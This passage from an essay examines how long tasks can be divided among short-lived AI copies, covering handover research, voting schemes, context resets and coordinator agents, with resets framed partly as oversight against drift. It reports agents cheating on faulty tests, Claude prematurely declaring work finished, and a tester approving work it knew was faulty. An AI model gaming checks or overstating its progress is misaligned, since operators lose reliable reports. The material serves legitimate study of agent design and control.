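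Some players started labelling their notes so that readers could skip parts, and others spent turns tidying the document. But more explanation doesn't always help. Goldhaber and Evans point to an experiment in which people passed on techniques for using a tool. Passing on a theory of why a technique worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early.

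A chain of the scholar's copies would have an advantage over these strangers, because each copy could guess what notes in her own style meant. But forty-one different programmers missed the faulty line, and forty-one copies of one person would be even more likely to miss the same thing for the same reason.

### Judging one step of an argument

Ought also tested whether people can check an argument when each sees only one piece of it. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations as counterevidence. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

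The experiment produced 2,722 judgements on 49 complete argument trees, about half of them for true claims:

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so 69% is a modest success. It is also on the high side, because Ought chose the pass marks separately for each row after seeing the answers. With three other pass marks, the largest trees were 67%, 59% and 55% accurate. The last two rows differ by about one claim, which is far too little to show that the extra division helped.

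Many errors occurred because short quotations left out necessary context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the quotations the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as readers of the whole review could tell from scattered details, such as one character's college degree. In another review, a paragraph of small scenes made the reviewer's approval plain, although no single sentence expressed it. If a copy of the scholar receives only one sentence from a minister's speech, it could misread that sentence in the same way.

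The rule that every step must pass means that true claims with large trees are often rejected. If judges pass each sound step 90% of the time, a true claim with four steps passes 66% of the time, and one with twenty steps only 12%. The rule suits an operator who worries much more about accepting false claims than about rejecting true ones, as Ought did.

### Handing over patients

Hospitals have long had to weigh fatigue against handovers, because shorter shifts keep doctors fresher but mean that each patient is handed over more often.

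The iCOMPARE trial, which published its mortality results in 2019, randomly assigned 63 American training programmes in internal medicine to standard or flexible rules on shift length. The standard rules limited first-year doctors to 16-hour shifts, and the flexible rules allowed longer ones. Over the trial year, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.7% to 12.2% under the standard rules and from 12.6% to 12.5% under the flexible ones. The flexible rules met the trial's own test for being no worse on mortality.

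The ROSTERS trial (2020) compared shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of at most 16 hours in six children's intensive care units. Doctors on the shorter shifts made serious errors more often, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. But they looked after more patients each (8.8 compared with 6.7), and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this. An operator can avoid this extra workload by starting as many copies as the work needs.

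The form of the handover seems to matter more than the number of handovers. In the I-PASS study (2014), doctors at nine hospitals learned to hand over patients in a fixed order: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions, and plans for what might go wrong, after which the receiver repeats what they heard. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions and preventable injuries from 4.7 to 3.3, while handovers took about as long as before. The study compared periods before and after the training, so other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the improvement.

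An ordinary reset skips the last step because the old instance ends before the new one has read anything. The scholar's operator could instead pause the old instance, have the new one read the notes and repeat back what it thinks it has to do, then wake the old one for two minutes to correct it. The old instance ends slightly later, but the only instance that knows what the notes were supposed to convey can check whether the new one understood them.

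### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task much more finely than Ought did. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, made each move. Every call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

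A model that makes one error in a thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing such a task alone. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled several answers for each move until one was k votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the chance of completing s moves without an error is:

(1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)^(−s)

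With p = 0.999 and the million or so moves of the puzzle, this gives:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The researchers required a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly. It also discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these were often signs of confusion. Without that filter, more moves had two wrong answers in a row.

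Voting worked because the errors were mostly random slips. In two runs over the same 10,000 sample moves, no move was wrong in both. Copies of one scholar are less likely to make independent errors.

In this puzzle, the shortest possible episodes were also the cheapest. If one call makes many moves, two answers count as the same vote only if their whole sequences match. By the researchers' formula, with one error per thousand moves, giving each call 1,000 moves would nearly double the cost, and giving it 10,000 would multiply it by about 15,000. A longer record of past moves would not have helped, so the calls avoided the start-up work that limits long projects.

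But the puzzle came already divided into steps. The instructions contained a complete strategy, the position of twenty disks fits in a few lines, and every move had one correct answer. Meyerson and colleagues did this deliberately, to test models' ability to carry out a plan separately from their ability to think of one. They call it an open question which important problems are hard to divide this way. A more general version of the system, in which models also propose and vote on the divisions, gave promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

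They also see an advantage for safety, since a model that sees only one small step has little chance to do harm or to plan with others. But steps that small make little use of a human imitation's judgment. Moving one disk is close to the rote work Yudkowsky described, and the operator doesn't need an imitation of a fair-minded legal scholar to do it.

### Agents that begin with an empty window

Programming projects are less orderly than the puzzle, but they leave more for a later session to use than a conversation does. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares coding agents to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. When Anthropic asked its model Claude to build a copy of a chat website over many sessions, two things went wrong. In early sessions, Claude attempted too much at once and ran out of context with a feature half built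 and undocumented, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, Claude would start a new session, see that a lot was working, and declare the job finished.

Anthropic's solution was to have the first session write a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and start a progress file. Each later session worked on one feature, updated the file and left the code in good order. The list helped with both problems because it gave every session a job small enough to finish and showed how much work remained.

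*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) advises keeping a record of failed approaches and why they failed, so that later sessions don't repeat them. In the post's main example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote software that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. In a few days, the software's main results were within one percent of an established program's. The agent could check its work against that program at any time, but for a while it tested only one set of starting values and missed errors that appeared with other values.

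Some models keep much better notes than others. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes versions of Claude that played a Pokémon game and kept notes in files. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its failures, and had won three of the game's badges. Opus 4.6 is also a much better model, so its notes may explain only part of its progress.

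In a post on building whole applications, Anthropic reports that it first used resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as its context window filled up. Summarising the earlier conversation did not fix this, but starting a fresh agent with written notes did. Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, so the engineers removed the resets and ran one continuous session with automatic summaries. Opus 4.6 later worked on a music program for more than two hours without anyone dividing the job into stages.

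This weakens Hanson's hope that operators will keep runs short just because short runs are cheaper. Once a model can work longer without losing track, resets may only add cost, which operators would have to accept for the sake of safety.

### Restarting, summarising or carrying on

More recent results are more favourable to fresh starts. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents built whole programs and could compare them with a reference version. Some sessions then continued with their memory intact, while others took over the unfinished code with no memory. The fresh sessions improved the code more over the first hour in all six comparisons. With GPT-6.1 Sol on one project, a fresh session was 3.5 points ahead after an hour, while the session that kept its memory gained almost nothing in twelve more hours. At an equal cost of $153, two chains of fresh sessions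 scored 91.7 and 89.3, and a session that kept its context scored 82.5.

Fresh starts also help with web searches. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts online. Whenever the agent's history grew too long, *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) cleared everything except the question and a short task description. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the language model of the same name, deleted all but the five most recent search results and then added full restarts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) compared full histories with summaries and with "folding", which reduces each finished sub-task to its result.

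| Source | Score with the full history | Score with a shorter history |
|---|---|---|
| *QuarkMedSearch* | 47.0% | 57.6% with restarts |
| *GLM-5* | 55.3% | 62.0% with old results deleted, 75.9% with restarts as well |
| *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* | 44.6% | 54.2% with summaries, 60.0% with folding |

The last two rows use the same model, but their starting scores differ by more than ten points. The software around the model therefore affects scores too, and scores from different rows are not comparable.

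Restarting helps partly because it gives the agent another try. An agent that chooses a bad search plan early tends to stick to it, while a fresh one may choose a better plan. *AgentSwing* (2026) finds that each short attempt is less likely to finish than one long run, but that enough attempts can more than make up for it. Suppose one long run succeeds 60% of the time and a short attempt only 30%. If the short attempts fail independently, five of them succeed at least once with probability:

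1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

Restarting from scratch works for a question with one hidden answer that the agent can recognise, but not for a job that needs to combine findings from several attempts. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) points out that a full restart throws those findings away. For example, five fresh attempts at writing a constitution would produce five incomplete drafts.

Coding agents that take over unfinished work without notes or a transcript can often work out what happened from the code, but they need more actions to finish. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at set points and gave the unfinished code to successors, some with notes or a transcript and some without. The extra information reduced the number of actions successors needed by 20% to 59%, depending on the model, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on how many tasks they solved.

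An unfinished search saves the next worker much less work. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a stronger model took over web searches from a cheaper one and received the full history. It needed 30.4 further steps on average, compared with 33.4 when it started from scratch, so the cheaper model's 23 steps saved it only three. Starting from scratch also cost less and gave slightly better results.

Some knowledge never reaches the notes. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studies chains of agents that have to work out a hidden rule over several "lives". For most of the chain, no single agent can interpret the observations yet. An agent leaves them out of its notes because it doesn't know that they matter, so the next agent can't compare them with its own.

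Suppose the interior minister makes concessions only on the day after a cabinet meeting. One copy of the scholar sees him give way on a Wednesday, and another sees him refuse on a Friday. Neither writes down the day, because neither has reason to think it matters. A single scholar who attended all the meetings with him might notice the pattern after a month, but fifty copies who each attended one could write excellent notes and never find it.

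A partial remedy is to keep everything and let later workers look things up. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a complete log of each session, stored outside the context window, which an agent can reread in pieces. Anthropic's reason is that it is hard to predict what later work will need. A copy of the scholar who suspected that the day mattered could use such a log to check the dates of all fifty meetings. But somebody would still have to suspect this, and later workers would also inherit every plea, bad habit and mistaken argument that shorter notes would have left out.

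*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that summarising at fixed intervals often interrupts a sub-task and erases information the agent still needs. Resetting the scholar exactly on the hour would cause the same problem. It would be better to treat the hour as a maximum and let her stop after fifty minutes if she has just finished an article. Her notes should also cite their sources because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect the errors in a summary from the summary alone.

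### One long-lived coordinator

An operator can avoid some handovers by having one long-running instance send small jobs to short-lived workers. In the $153 comparison, an agent with parallel helpers scored 90.1, between the scores of the two chains of fresh sessions. On one project, such teams using the older GPT-5.6 Sol beat every single-agent method by 5.5 to 8.7 points at equal cost. Anthropic found a smaller benefit for web searches, where helpers raised Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score by 2.8% over its best single-agent result.

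Separate roles can also improve checking. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work, so it used one agent to plan, another to build and a third to test. Together they built a program for making video games whose games ran, while the games from a single agent's program did not respond to the player. Using three agents cost more than twenty times as much. The tester also needed several rounds of correction because it initially approved work in which it had found real faults.

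How well a project can be split among agents depends on how much its parts affect one another. Mishra-Sharma contrasts the Big Bang software with a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude built over about 2,000 sessions. Many agents could work on the compiler in parallel. In the Big Bang software, a small error early in the calculation changes everything after it, so Mishra-Sharma thinks a single agent may do better by working through it in order and using helpers for particular jobs.

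For the scholar's operator, a long-lived coordinator brings back the risk of drift that the resets were meant to reduce. If her workers restart every hour but the copy that directs them runs for 500 hours, that copy may drift the whole time, and it writes all the workers' instructions. The operator could replace the coordinator every few days with a fresh copy from the original snapshot, which could consult a full log. The coordinator's knowledge of the project would then have to survive a handover, but only once every few days.

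Something similar can happen when one process maintains the shared notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and tidies the agents' memory. It might detect that the interior minister gives way after cabinet meetings, if the session records include the dates. But a mistake in its edits would reach every later worker. Users can review the changes before they take effect, and an operator worried about drift should do so.

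### An imitation with a growing memory

Most of these agents don't imitate anyone. A rare exception is a 2026 recreation of Igor Kiriluk, a Russian researcher who died in 2022. With his mother's help, its maker assembled about 4,000 pages of his private messages, scientific papers and other people's memories of him, and instructed language models to act as him. Friends can write to it, and one thought it captured his style and interests very accurately.

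The recreation restarts itself every half hour to consider what to do next. A technical description written by the coding agent that built the system puts the pauses between its independent actions at 30 to 180 minutes. These restarts are nearly the opposite of the resets Shulman proposed, because the system keeps its whole chat history and updates its memory. In its first 22 days, it ran more than 740 sessions and collected over 14,000 lines of memories.

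According to the same description, an early version did not retain corrections. If a friend told it that an article had come out months ago, it would acknowledge this but later say again that it should finish the article. The original file about Kiriluk never changed, and it outweighed the conversation. The system now starts by reading a separate list of facts, which it updates after every conversation and which overrides the older material.

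The maker still reports that the recreation often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished dissertation, and that somebody has to correct errors every day. This is one informal case without measurements, so it can't show how common such problems are, but it suggests that a complete memory doesn't guarantee continuity. A full reset might not stop the recreation from returning to the dissertation either, because the dissertation was also prominent in its starting material.

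### Which parts of a constitution would divide well

The successful projects had some features in common. Somebody could check the work as it went along, as with the moves in the puzzle or the features of the website. The next worker needed little information, or could get it from the work itself. And there was an obvious next thing to do. The scholar's own tasks differ widely in these respects:

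| Task | Can anyone check each step? | What must the next copy know? | Is the next action clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting cross-references | Yes, against the text | Which articles are done | Yes |
| Drafting a chapter from an agreed outline | Partly, against the outline | The outline and the draft | Usually |
| Finding out why two chapters conflict | Only after someone finds the cause | Both chapters and the reasons behind them | Often not |
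| Leading talks with the ministers | Not until the ministers react | Months of impressions | Rarely |

Short episodes should work well for the first task and reasonably well for the second. The third resembles the relay task in which 41 players searched for one faulty line. An hour is six times as long as those programmers had, but two chapters of a constitution may take much longer to understand than their program did. The last task is probably unsuitable, for the same reasons that made the 500-hour negotiator hard to replace.

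A good check has to measure what the operator wants. The agents in Vaid's experiments had automatic tests, and many cheated because one test was wrong. An agent could just as easily satisfy a check that every chapter mentions the courts by adding a worthless clause.

The operator can also create some of these features. Anthropic's list of 200 items turned one vague request into many clear jobs, and the scholar's first copy could do the same for the constitution. Its plan should probably stay general. Anthropic kept its planning agent away from fine technical detail because one wrong detail would have spread through everything built on the plan. If even a general plan takes the scholar more than one episode, the operator needs a longer limit for planning more than for any other part of the job.

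Before choosing an episode length, the operator could have copies draft the same chapter in episodes of one, four and eight hours, keeping total hours equal. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* recommends scoring partial progress as well as finished tasks, and including a group of workers who receive no notes. If the copies with notes get no further than those without, the handovers are passing on nothing useful, and the operator should lengthen the episodes or divide the chapter differently.
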